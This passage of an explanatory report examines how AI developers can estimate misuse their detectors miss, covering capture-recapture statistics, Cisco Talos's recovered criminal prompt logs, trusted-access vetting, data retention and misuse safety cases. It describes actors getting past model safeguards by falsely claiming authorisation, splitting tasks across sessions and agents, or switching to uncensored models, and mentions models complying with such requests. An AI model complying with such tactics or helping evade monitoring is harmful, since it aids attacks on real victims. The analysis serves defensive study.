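| Caught by both | 120 | 1 | 121 |

The developer sees only the detectors' totals, and calculates:

320 × 260 / 121 ≈ 688

The detectors found 459 different actors, so the developer concludes that they missed about 229. They actually missed 541.

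The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change an actor's chance of being on the other. Here, the second detector caught 38% of the actors on the first list (121 of 320) but only 26% of all the actors. The first list consists mostly of careless people, who are also easy for the second detector to catch.

If the skilled actors hid so well that neither detector caught any of them, the estimate would fall to exactly 600. The developer would have a very accurate count of the careless actors and might mistake it for the total.

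Investigators could try to separate the groups by grading the skill of everyone they caught. In the example, the formula would then give the right answers, 600 and 400. But the estimate of 400 skilled actors would depend on a single person who appeared on both lists. About 37% of the time, no skilled actor would happen to appear on both, and the formula would give no estimate. If two did, the estimate would halve to 200.

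Other kinds of dependence make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 500 malware authors and 500 propagandists. One detector catches 50% of the malware authors and 5% of the propagandists, and the other does the reverse. Each list contains 275 actors, only 25 are on both, and the formula gives an estimate of 3,025 actors instead of 1,000.

Bans have a similar effect. If the first detector's bans take effect before the second detector has seen the accounts, almost no accounts can be on both lists. A developer can avoid this by running both detectors on the same stored records. It also has to make sure an alarm from one detector doesn't lead investigators to check the other, because such referrals increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

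Account rotation can also inflate the estimate. If each detector catches a different account belonging to the same actor and nobody links them, the developer counts two people and no overlap. If the developer recognised only 60 of the 121 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 688 to about 1,390. A large error of this kind can offset a large error in the opposite direction and produce a figure that looks sensible.

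### Disputes over estimates of hidden crime

Statisticians have argued about this method for almost two centuries, and they now also argue about its use to estimate hidden crime. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reviews its use for modern slavery, where researchers compare lists of victims kept by the police, charities and other organisations. The best-known result is a British government estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The lists contained 2,744 different people, so about three-quarters of the estimated victims were unrecorded.

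Critics doubt that the method's assumptions hold. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave it up in the 1820s after a colleague questioned them. In 1999, Richard Cormack wrote that many such estimates in medicine were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". In 2019, other researchers raised much the same objections to the slavery estimates, and the researchers who had produced key estimates replied.

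Defenders of the approach point out that it is often the only option, because ordinary surveys do not reach people in captivity. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), which grew out of the British estimate, adds that prevalence figures make the public and politicians more aware of the problem. Researchers have used the same approach to count war casualties and people who inject drugs.

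Binette and Steorts show that more data cannot settle the argument, because every such estimate needs an assumption about how the people on no list relate to the people on at least one. They quote an earlier paper's statement that this relation "can neither be learned from data nor tested". They prove that if some people are easier to find than others on both lists, an estimate from two lists is too low in large samples. In one of their examples, the lists together contain 20% of the population and the estimate is five-ninths of the true number.

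Adding lists is of limited help. With three or more, the estimate can be too high or too low. In one model, about three-quarters of the population was on no list, and people varied moderately in how easy they were to find. The estimates were about half the true number, and going from three lists to six made almost no difference.

They also tested the method on real data by treating one organisation's list as if it were the whole population. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers estimated the known total of 94 using only the overlaps among those 40. Excluding one outlier, the estimates across all such tests averaged 16% to 41% too low, depending on the statistical model.

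Binette and Steorts find these results encouraging, but note that the test leaves out people who are hard to find, because everyone in it is on at least one organisation's list. They also found that adding or removing a few cases could change the estimate a great deal. When the data changed slightly, one model's narrow range for Britain widened to between about four and 12 times the number of recorded victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000 people.

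An AI developer faces the same difficulties, and malicious actors also deliberately avoid its lists. Its two detectors may have learned from the same confirmed cases and so have the same weaknesses. The developer can reasonably treat a two-detector estimate as a minimum if it has handled bans and linked accounts correctly and its detectors look for the same kinds of misuse. In the first example, this raises the minimum from 459 actors to 688, which is an improvement but still far too low.

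### Logs from criminals' own machines

The developer can avoid some of these problems by using a list that does not depend on its own detectors. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of prompt logs from criminals' machines. Some AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, save users' requests on the computer they run on. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers exposed these records online through their own security mistakes, and Cisco's researchers found them.

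Judging by the logs, safeguards did little to stop most of these actors. Talos found only simple tricks. Often the actor claimed to own the target or to have permission to attack it, and the model accepted this without proof. Some actors split risky work over several sessions. In one case, a toolkit divided break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Laboratory studies have also split up tasks, but these operators broke into a series of real organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. The researchers found little or no sign that a model had objected.

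Models sometimes refused, but often too late or with little effect. One actor got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic before the model started refusing. Another switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which did the work and later copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The developer of the model that refused would have had a record of the refusals but no sign of the theft.

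Talos also found that an actor's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Skilled users built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems, while novices made tools that technically worked but that they could not fix or improve. One operator had AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, in which technical skill was a weak guide to risk, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic graded requests and their possible consequences, while Talos could sometimes look at the actor's own machine and see stolen files and records of failed attacks. AI may help novices attempt nearly as much as experts without helping them succeed as often.

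The sample over-represents careless people, as a developer's record does, because actors who delete the logs or secure the server properly do not appear in it. It also leaves out people who used AI only in a browser or on a tool that keeps no local record. Talos picked its cases to show the range of what it found, so they are no basis for estimating what share of criminals get past safeguards. Even a recovered log can leave AI's role unclear. One actor used AI to manage servers and mined cryptocurrency on a network of hijacked computers, with as many as 582 connected at once, but the logs did not directly connect the AI to the mining software.

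Still, someone who secures a server badly may disguise their requests well. Talos found these people through their badly secured servers, while a developer's monitor catches people because of what they ask. A developer could match the recovered logs to its own records and count how many of the actors it had already caught. If 40 of them had used its service and it had caught ten, its detection rate would be 25%, with a plausible range of 14% to 40%, measured on real criminals instead of testers. The rate for capable actors would be lower if people who secure their servers badly also tend to disguise their requests badly.

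Matching would also let the developer correct the labels on old requests that reviewers wrongly cleared. Some of the requests will probably lead to innocent customers, because some of the hackers appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts, according to Axios.

### Victims, investigators and other developers

Incident response, the work of investigating a break-in and repairing the damage, starts with the victim. Responders recover malware, trace the attacker's steps and sometimes find the attacker's own server. They can therefore discover attacks by people whom AI companies never flagged.

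The Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware illustrates how the two views complement each other. Anthropic saw the group prepare and run its attacks, which included taking over hotel guest Wi-Fi to infect visitors' devices. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on the same method of theft. If responders had described ten such groups that year and the developer had caught four of them on its service, the developer would know that each of the other six had either escaped its detection, used other models, or used no AI.

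Responders often cannot tell which of these is true. Malware written with AI may look the same as malware written by a person, and the victim's computers may hold no evidence of which model was used. Victims may also not notice attackers who leave few traces. Responders see only attacks that reached a victim, so they cannot help much with a weapons project that is still in a laboratory. Governments, United Nations panels and other outside investigators have uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but this work can take years.

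Other developers can help measure what detection misses when actors divide their work among companies. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Each developer could see only one part of the scheme. Anthropic gave the relevant details to the other companies, which could then check whether they had already noticed the studio's accounts.

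Suppose a rival reports 30 actors who also used the developer's service, and the developer had already caught 18 of them. That 60% probably overstates the developer's detection rate, because the rival's classifiers, like the developer's, catch careless people most easily. The estimate would be more useful if the rival had found the actors through victims or recovered logs. Developers also need an arrangement for exchanging such details lawfully and reliably.

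### A range instead of one number

These methods cover different groups of people, so averaging their results would make no sense. A developer can instead use some to set a minimum for the total and others to estimate how much higher it might be.

Take the 1,000 actors again. The two detectors caught 459 of them, and investigators graded 420 as careless and 39 as skilled. Suppose planted tests show that the detectors together catch 70% of careless actors. Of 100 skilled testers they catch ten, so the detection rate for such testers is probably between 5.5% and 17.4%. The developer divides each group by its detection rate:

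careless actors: 420 / 70% = 600

skilled actors: 39 / 17.4% ≈ 220, up to 39 / 5.5% ≈ 710

It also audits a random sample of 30,000 of its 10 million users and finds no misuse that its detectors missed. By the 3/n rule, the detectors could still be missing up to about 1,000 actors whom a reviewer would recognise.

| Evidence | Estimated number of actors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | At least 459 | Leaves out everyone the detectors missed |
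| Capture–recapture | About 688 | Too low if skilled actors avoid both detectors |
| Planted tests | About 820 to 1,310 | Assumes that real actors behave like testers |
| Planted tests, if real skilled actors are half as easy to catch | About 1,050 to 2,020 | "Half" is a guess |
| Random audit | Up to about 1,460, including confirmed cases | Leaves out misuse that reviewers cannot recognise |

The developer could reasonably report at least 459 actors and probably between 800 and 2,000. It should publish the assumption behind each end of the range, as Binette and Steorts recommend for slavery estimates, so readers who disagree with an assumption can replace it. If matching with recovered logs later showed that the detection rate for skilled actors was only 3%, the developer would raise its estimate towards the upper end.

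Separate ranges for the two groups are more useful than the total. The estimate for careless actors is fairly stable at about 600, but the estimate for skilled actors, who are the most likely to cause serious harm, runs from about 220 to 1,420. The developer would therefore learn more from another 100 tests of skilled misuse than from another 1,000 tests of careless misuse.

This range excludes people who use local models, and it may also exclude users of the service whose requests nobody can distinguish from legitimate work. The developer should list both groups beside the range as unmeasured, because leaving them out would amount to counting them as zero.

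## Changing access so that misuse can be seen

Better analysis of the same records cannot show whether three unconnected accounts belong to one criminal or three strangers. Sun and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory which states that no calculation on a set of data can add information the data lack. To learn more, the developer has to change what it records, which usually means changing who may use the service and on what terms.

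Reliable identity checks let investigators link accounts opened with the same passport and read their requests together. Institutional affiliation helps show a user's purpose, since a hospital's security team has an obvious reason to analyse malware. Retained data let investigators search past requests once they know what to look for. A rival, a victim or the police may also know what somebody did with the answers. Charging for each new identity doesn't reveal misuse by itself, but it limits how many accounts an actor can afford to spread a project across.

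Sun and colleagues also mention scoped authorisation, which is permission limited to a particular purpose or system. A security firm could register the networks its clients have asked it to test. A request aimed at any other network would then stand out, even if its wording was otherwise identical.

### The price of starting again

A ban costs an actor whatever it takes to replace the account. If a project needs T days of access, an account survives L days on average and a replacement costs c, then for projects that outlast a single account:

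total cost ≈ c × T / L

For a project of 90 days, with invented prices, the totals are:

| Cost of one identity | Accounts last 30 days | Accounts last 3 days | Accounts last 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15 | $150 | $450 |
| $100 | $300 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |

If the project is worth $20,000 to the actor, bans make it unprofitable in only two of the nine cases, both with the most expensive identity. If accounts cost $5 each, banning every one within a day would barely affect the actor. To deter the actor by faster detection alone, the developer would have to ban each account after about 32 minutes.

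Short tasks don't fit the formula, because the actor needs at least one identity however quickly the work goes. The reseller's customer who had Claude write an orthopoxvirus grant application finished in about an hour, before a ban was likely. Only a check before access can help with such work. Resellers also split the cost of an identity among their customers. This one had more than a dozen, so a $2,000 identity would have cost each of them less than $170.

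Expensive identities also make it harder for attackers to learn by trial and error. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time. If one attempt in 20 gets through and every blocked attempt gets the attacker's account banned, a success takes about 20 identities on average. Those would cost $100 at $5 each, or $40,000 at $2,000 each. But a developer that bans people for a single blocked request will also ban many honest users whose requests it blocked by mistake.

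An access requirement can take time to meet instead of money. Anthropic asks small security-testing firms without the usual credentials to show a business registration at least one year old. An actor who loses one company a month would have to register a dozen a year ahead or buy old ones, whereas an honest firm that has been trading for a year already meets the requirement.

### Who gets in

The simplest check is an identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company may ask users for one when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of its integrity and safety checks. An individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital documents and student cards. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Passing the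 check proves only that somebody presented the document at the time, and someone else could be using the account a month later.

Under trusted access, a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. OpenAI calls its cyber programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for a separate life sciences programme.

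| Programme | Who can join | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity, the security work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of testing experience and staff background checks | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
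| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same factors, for more advanced work | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and special cyber models |
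| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Mainline models for approved research |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or an accreditation for security testing. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Approved users still aren't allowed to use Claude for extortion or mass destruction of data, and Anthropic prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent.

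OpenAI is stricter with newer models. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI forbids members from reselling access or building it into products for customers. Individuals must also secure their accounts, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists hardware security keys among the things they should check.

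In biology, OpenAI relies partly on institutions to supervise their own people. In its terms, it asks about channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for watching for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI reviews organisations separately before they can use its specialised biology model through the API, according to its *GPT-Rosalind*. Anthropic is further behind here. In August 2026, *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was setting up a programme with the US government to open its Mythos-class models to life scientists, and had enrolled the first participants.

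The published results are mostly counts of the people and organisations given access. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June the number was about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

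These numbers don't show whether vetting works. Outsiders would also need to know how many malicious applicants the companies turned away and how many approved users later misused their access. The programme pages give neither figure. A developer could estimate the first by having authorised testers apply with forged or borrowed credentials.

Even imperfect vetting could make misuse much easier to study. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the developer accepts 90% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. It admits 8,910 legitimate users and five malicious ones, so the malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.06%. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each user could check them all in less than a year, which would be impossible for a service with 10 million users.

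The five who got in are presumably the best at looking legitimate, though, and a programme for security testers is a good place to hide misuse because its members are supposed to ask for attack code. A reviewer would have to find out whether the target's owner had agreed to the test, which the request may not show.

### Does biology require trusted access?

In September 2026, Anthropic argued that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". Classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, so Anthropic wants to add information about the account and the institution, keep enough data to notice misuse, and keep filtering the most dangerous material.

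The five biological cases in the same report support some parts of this argument better than others. In two of them, the classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to, blocking the chikungunya grant application and keeping the bird flu researcher on weak models. These cases show that scientists will go to some trouble to get around restrictions, but not that filters fail.

The orthopoxvirus case is stronger evidence. The classifiers allowed Claude to write the whole application because it proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes disable the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. The account belonged to a reseller. A rule that only verified laboratories could make such requests, and only for themselves, would have blocked the reseller unless it had a laboratory's credentials.

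Anthropic banned the researchers in the two toxin cases for being in unsupported regions, and vetting would probably have excluded them for the same reason. But if they had made the same requests from a university in a supported country, they might well have met requirements like OpenAI's, with a real identity, a real employer and a medical purpose that fitted the employer's mission.

Vetting therefore means judging the user's institution rather than the user's intent. That is often easier, but it can fail badly when the institution itself is behind the misuse. Most of Biopreparat's scientists could have answered questions about their own purpose honestly without exposing the Soviet weapons programme.

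Anthropic's cases are good evidence that filters alone are not enough. They can't show how well trusted access works, because none of the five researchers had been through it. The phrase "the only safe way" also leaves out controls at later stages, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a project regardless of which model it used. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the cases, describes gaps in that screening and in US rules on risky research.

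The argument also has a practical difficulty. Claude Opus 5, which wrote the orthopoxvirus application, was available to the public. If trusted access is to cover that kind of help, the developer has to remove it for everyone else, including on older models. Anthropic has been moving partly in the other direction. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, the fields of all five cases, so the two policies are compatible, but the line between these fields and the rest of biology now matters a great deal.

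### Keeping the evidence

Knowing who a user is doesn't help much if nobody can later read what they did. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for Mythos models. Anthropic also requires retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, except that organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may use the programme with zero data retention for their internal work.

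Joining Daybreak does not give a customer zero data retention, which OpenAI treats as a separate question. A customer who already has zero data retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. When OpenAI introduced an earlier cyber model in April, Botcrawl reported, it warned that it might limit access where it could see less of how the model was used, such as under zero data retention or through services run by other companies.

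Customers have good reasons to resist. A security team's requests may describe holes in its own network that it has not yet fixed, so a month of them would be valuable to a thief. Hospitals and law firms have duties to patients and clients that still apply when a developer wants to look for criminals.

Anthropic plans a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control once it is generally available. This should work well against someone who has stolen a customer's key, since the customer will want to help. It may work less well if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because it would then control the evidence of its own misuse. Much depends on what Anthropic's monitoring can record without the customer's cooperation.

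Thirty days of retention is also short for a retrospective search. If investigators discover a 90-day project on its last day, they can read only the final third of it, plus anything the developer had already flagged and kept. If a tip arrived six weeks after the project ended, at most the flagged material would remain. Longer retention would fix this, but every extra month puts more confidential material at risk.

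### What companies tell each other

Anthropic passed its findings about the covert platform for life scientists to the other AI companies involved and to governments. In the dating-app case, it also told Apple and Google how the apps hid features during app-store review. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic continually shares technical indicators, attackers' methods and investigative findings with partners in government and industry. Indicators are traces, such as server addresses and domain names, that are easy to check against another company's logs but also easy for an actor to replace.

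A verified identity is much harder to replace. Anthropic says that verification data stay between the user, the company and its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure. This protects users, but it also makes each identity more valuable to an actor, because a ban at one company need not end access at the others. Suppose an actor pays $2,000 for a verified identity and uses it at four AI companies in turn, lasting a month at each. Access then costs $500 a month. If the first company's ban ended access at all four, it would cost $2,000 a month.

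Mistaken bans would spread in the same way. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and under automatic sharing each affected user could have lost access to every major model at once. A company that receives a name should treat it as a reason to investigate and make its own decision. That is probably also safer legally, since competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to refuse a customer. Privacy law and confidentiality clauses can also limit what a company may share.

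Competition gives companies other reasons not to share detailed warnings. Rivals may learn from them which safeguards failed and what customers are using the model for. The company that investigated also pays the full cost, while its competitors benefit for free.

Governments depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them about misuse. Anthropic points out that AI developers now see information that governments and international bodies do not, because researchers inadvertently disclose sensitive work to the model. It suggests that early warnings could inform policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. But Gounder emphasises that Anthropic acted voluntarily in its biological cases, and she sees no legal guardrails against such use. Officials who rely on these warnings hear only about cases that the company has detected and chosen to report.

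Even a company willing to share what it finds may withhold the details that would let others act. In its public account of the biological cases, Anthropic left out the institutions, countries and specific agents, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

### Objections from people outside the gate

Many people do not want to show a passport to use a chatbot. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports users' worries that Anthropic would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic replies that it does not train models on the data, and that its partner Persona holds the images, which Anthropic's staff can view when necessary, such as during an appeal. This reply addresses the worry about training better than the worry about leaks or court orders. A record linking a dissident's name to an account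 may be enough to put them in danger. Several cases in Anthropic's September report involve state security bodies that compile files on such people.

The best way to protect privacy is to check only people who want access to something dangerous. Anthropic, for example, tells programmers that they don't need to join its cyber programme to review code or fix known flaws. Fewer people have to choose between privacy and access when less is restricted, which is a good reason to remove unnecessary blocks before adding checks.

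Access checks also exclude some legitimate users, no matter how much they are willing to reveal. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access but not for the two higher levels. They can apply for Daybreak Blue but normally not for Daybreak Red. A talented self-taught tester without a company may be unable to get the tools that a mediocre consultancy receives. In the earlier example, the developer turned away 990 legitimate applicants to keep out 95 malicious ones.

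Scientists have complained too. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash when Claude Fable 5 came out and researchers learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers the programme only to select institutions that have service agreements with it.

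Developers can reduce the harm by accepting several kinds of proof and deciding quickly. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Small testing firms can submit certifications and a redacted client report instead of an accreditation. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company pays for some access for trusted developers of defences against biological threats. These measures do not help applicants in countries that the AI developer does not serve.

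Criminals can steal or borrow a verified identity, which is more useful to them than an ordinary account because the model refuses fewer requests. Some may qualify with their own identity and record. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into. Anthropic accepts bug bounty hunters for Defense Access, so this person might have looked like an excellent applicant.

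Account security can make stolen keys less useful. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the attacker who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks would have lost access within seven days, unless they could also steal the replacement. Stronger login rules do nothing about a verified employee who secretly works for someone else, so OpenAI's demand that institutions watch for insiders matters more in that case.

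Finally, people the developer turns away can use an open-weight model. Restricting access to the newest hacking abilities still delays them, by about half a year according to October's figures, but once open-weight models catch up, the restriction mainly inconveniences honest users. OpenAI's practice of relaxing safeguards for Blue members on older models before newer ones therefore makes sense, provided the company has checked that the older models' hacking abilities are available elsewhere.

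## Deciding on release when little misuse has been seen

If a developer has detected little misuse of its current models, how much that should count in favour of releasing the next one depends on how likely the developer was to notice misuse if there was any. The developer can calculate this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

### What an empty record is worth

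Suppose a developer considers two possibilities for the past six months: either nobody misused its model in some serious way, or 20 groups did. Before checking its records it thinks the two equally likely, so the odds are 1. It then finds no cases. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of 20 groups = earlier odds × chance of finding nothing if there were 20 / chance of finding nothing if there were none

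If there were no groups, the developer was certain to find nothing (ignoring false alarms). If there were 20, and it had the same independent chance of detecting each, it missed them all with a probability that depends on that chance:

30% chance each: 0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008, so the probability of 20 groups falls from 50% to under 0.1%

1% chance each: 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, so it falls from 50% to 0.82 / 1.82 ≈ 45%

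Although the records are empty in both cases, the developer can nearly rule out the 20 groups in the first case and has learned almost nothing in the second.

The number of groups matters too. Twenty groups give the developer 20 chances to notice something, but one group may be enough for a catastrophe. Starting from 50% each time, the probability that the groups exist after the developer finds none is:

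| Chance of detecting each group | 20 groups | 5 groups | 1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 14% | 41% |
| 10% | 11% | 37% | 47% |
| 1% | 45% | 49% | 50% |

To lower the probability of a single group from 50% to 5%, the developer would need about a 95% chance of detecting it. None of the estimates for skilled actors in the earlier examples is close to that.

In practice the developer doesn't know its detection rate either. Suppose it thinks 30% and 1% are equally likely. If it uses the average, 15.5%, it will conclude that the probability of 20 groups is about 3%. The right method is to average the chance of missing all 20 groups at each rate, 0.0008 and 0.82, which gives 0.41 and a probability of 29%. This is much higher because all 20 groups face the same detector, and a detector with a 1% rate will probably miss them all.

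### No cyber misuse found on Fable and Mythos

In its September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Across the seven kinds of misuse in the report, the only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation.

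Anthropic mentions safeguards that greatly reduce the ability of these models to perform harmful cyber tasks. That is plausible, since Zhipu gave up extracting hacking skills from Fable and moved to models it thought less protected. But attackers usually learn that a safeguard works by being blocked, so strong safeguards should produce a record of blocked attempts. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't count blocked attempts as malicious activity, or perhaps most attackers were content with the older models and never tried. It would help to know how many users had cyber requests blocked by Fable, and what they did next.

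The way investigators record cases may also affect how much misuse is attributed to Fable. When Fable came out, it passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model. An attacker who chose Fable could therefore have received answers from the older model, and investigators might have recorded the case under that model's name.

Restricted access is a good explanation for why little misuse of Mythos has been seen. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) describes the June launch as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for "a vetted few". About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview by then. If one applicant in 10,000 were malicious, 200 organisations chosen at random would have a 2% chance of including one, and vetting should lower that chance. Anthropic would therefore expect to find no misuse among them even if thousands of people without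 access wanted to use the model for attacks. The lack of misuse may be evidence about how well the vetting works, but it gives almost no support for releasing the model to everyone.

Fable had been public for only about nine weeks by the end of August. It launched in June, and ThreatCluster, which collects security headlines, lists reports that the US government forced a shutdown of both models in the middle of that month and that Anthropic had redeployed Fable by early July. Suppose Anthropic has a 5% chance each week of catching a particular group. It would have an 86% chance of catching a group that used Opus throughout the report's 39 weeks, but only a 37% chance of catching the same group in nine weeks on Fable. If five such groups had used Fable from its first day, Anthropic would have had a 10% chance of missing them all. With a 1% weekly chance of catching each group, the chance of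 missing all five rises to 64%.

Anthropic may have missed some cases. Skilled attackers have the most reason to want the strongest model and are the hardest to catch, and Anthropic warns in the report that sophisticated actors continually test its safeguards and detection. But the same investigators did catch a Russian espionage group using the older models.

The statement is much better evidence about ordinary attackers. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covered about 16 a week. If a tenth of that activity had taken place on Fable, nine weeks would have produced about 14 accounts, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. Few ordinary attackers were therefore openly using Fable for attacks, provided the statement covers every account the company banned, not just the operations its threat investigators studied. Safeguards and the availability of weaker models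 probably explain most of this. Short exposure and missed cases are still good explanations for finding no misuse by a handful of careful groups.

Anthropic could make such a statement far more informative by publishing a detection rate with it. Suppose it had planted 40 disguised attack projects on Fable during those nine weeks and caught 24, or 60%. A reader who initially thought it equally likely that there were five similarly skilled groups of attackers or none could then lower the probability of five from 50% to about 1%.

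### Building a safety case

A lack of observed misuse can rarely justify a release on its own, so a developer needs other evidence and a way to combine it. Safety-critical industries use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler kind, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help much with misuse. Once tests show that it is, the developer needs the second kind, which is an argument that the model's safeguards keep the risk low.

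Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for an imaginary developer. The developer wants to show that its model, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from one type of misuse above a preset threshold. It worries about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need more than two weeks to do large-scale harm.

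Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a skilled user intent on misuse would need answered. Then a red team, people paid to get round the safeguards, tries to obtain the answers. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered against the time spent evading the safeguards, and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the model would be without safeguards.

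Frequent bans would interrupt this test, so testers keep their accounts and take a time penalty whenever they would have lost one. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty for methods the testers can't legally use.

The result is an estimate of how much effort evasion takes. To turn effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

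risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, and safeguards reduce the average by making the work take longer. For example, a novice who needs 100 answers and asks for five a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days in total, and many people will have given up by then.

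Suppose 100 people try each year, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. If 30 of them would persist for the 20 days this takes without safeguards, but only five for the 60 days it takes with them, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 3 a year to 0.5. The developer then subtracts the number it would expect with no AI model, say 0.2, to find that the protected model adds 0.3 successes a year. It multiplies this by the harm per success and compares the result with its threshold.

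The main advantage of this method, as with planted tests, is that the developer doesn't have to catch any real misusers. Testers can also split up a harmful task, and the estimate then includes the time this takes.

But the estimate can go out of date after release, when far more people look for weaknesses. Someone may publish a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the model is available. Its testers search the internet for new methods and buy them on black markets, as a real novice might. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

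They chose a month arbitrarily, but show how to check whether it is short enough. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the novices needed time to finish their projects.

Misuse detected after release can disprove part of such an argument. If investigators find a novice who got round the safeguards in two days, the estimate of 40 days is wrong, at least for that method. A lack of detected misuse supports the argument only by the amount calculated with Bayes' rule. Deployment can also provide some of the argument's numbers, such as how quickly banned users return, but these will leave out users who return unnoticed.

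This safety case has a serious gap for skilled actors. It assumes that the testers are on average more competent than the people they stand in for. A developer can arrange that when those people are novices, but it would be much harder to hire a team better at evasion than a state intelligence service.

Clymer and colleagues also leave open how to deal with harm that takes only a few answers or a few days, for which a month's delay is too long. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. In the example above, if ten people instead of five would persist for 60 days, the added successes rise from 0.3 to 0.8 a year, and nobody can measure well how many people would persist. The developer can choose pessimistic values, but if it does so for every parameter, it may hold back safe models.

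### Can the lesson wait until after release?

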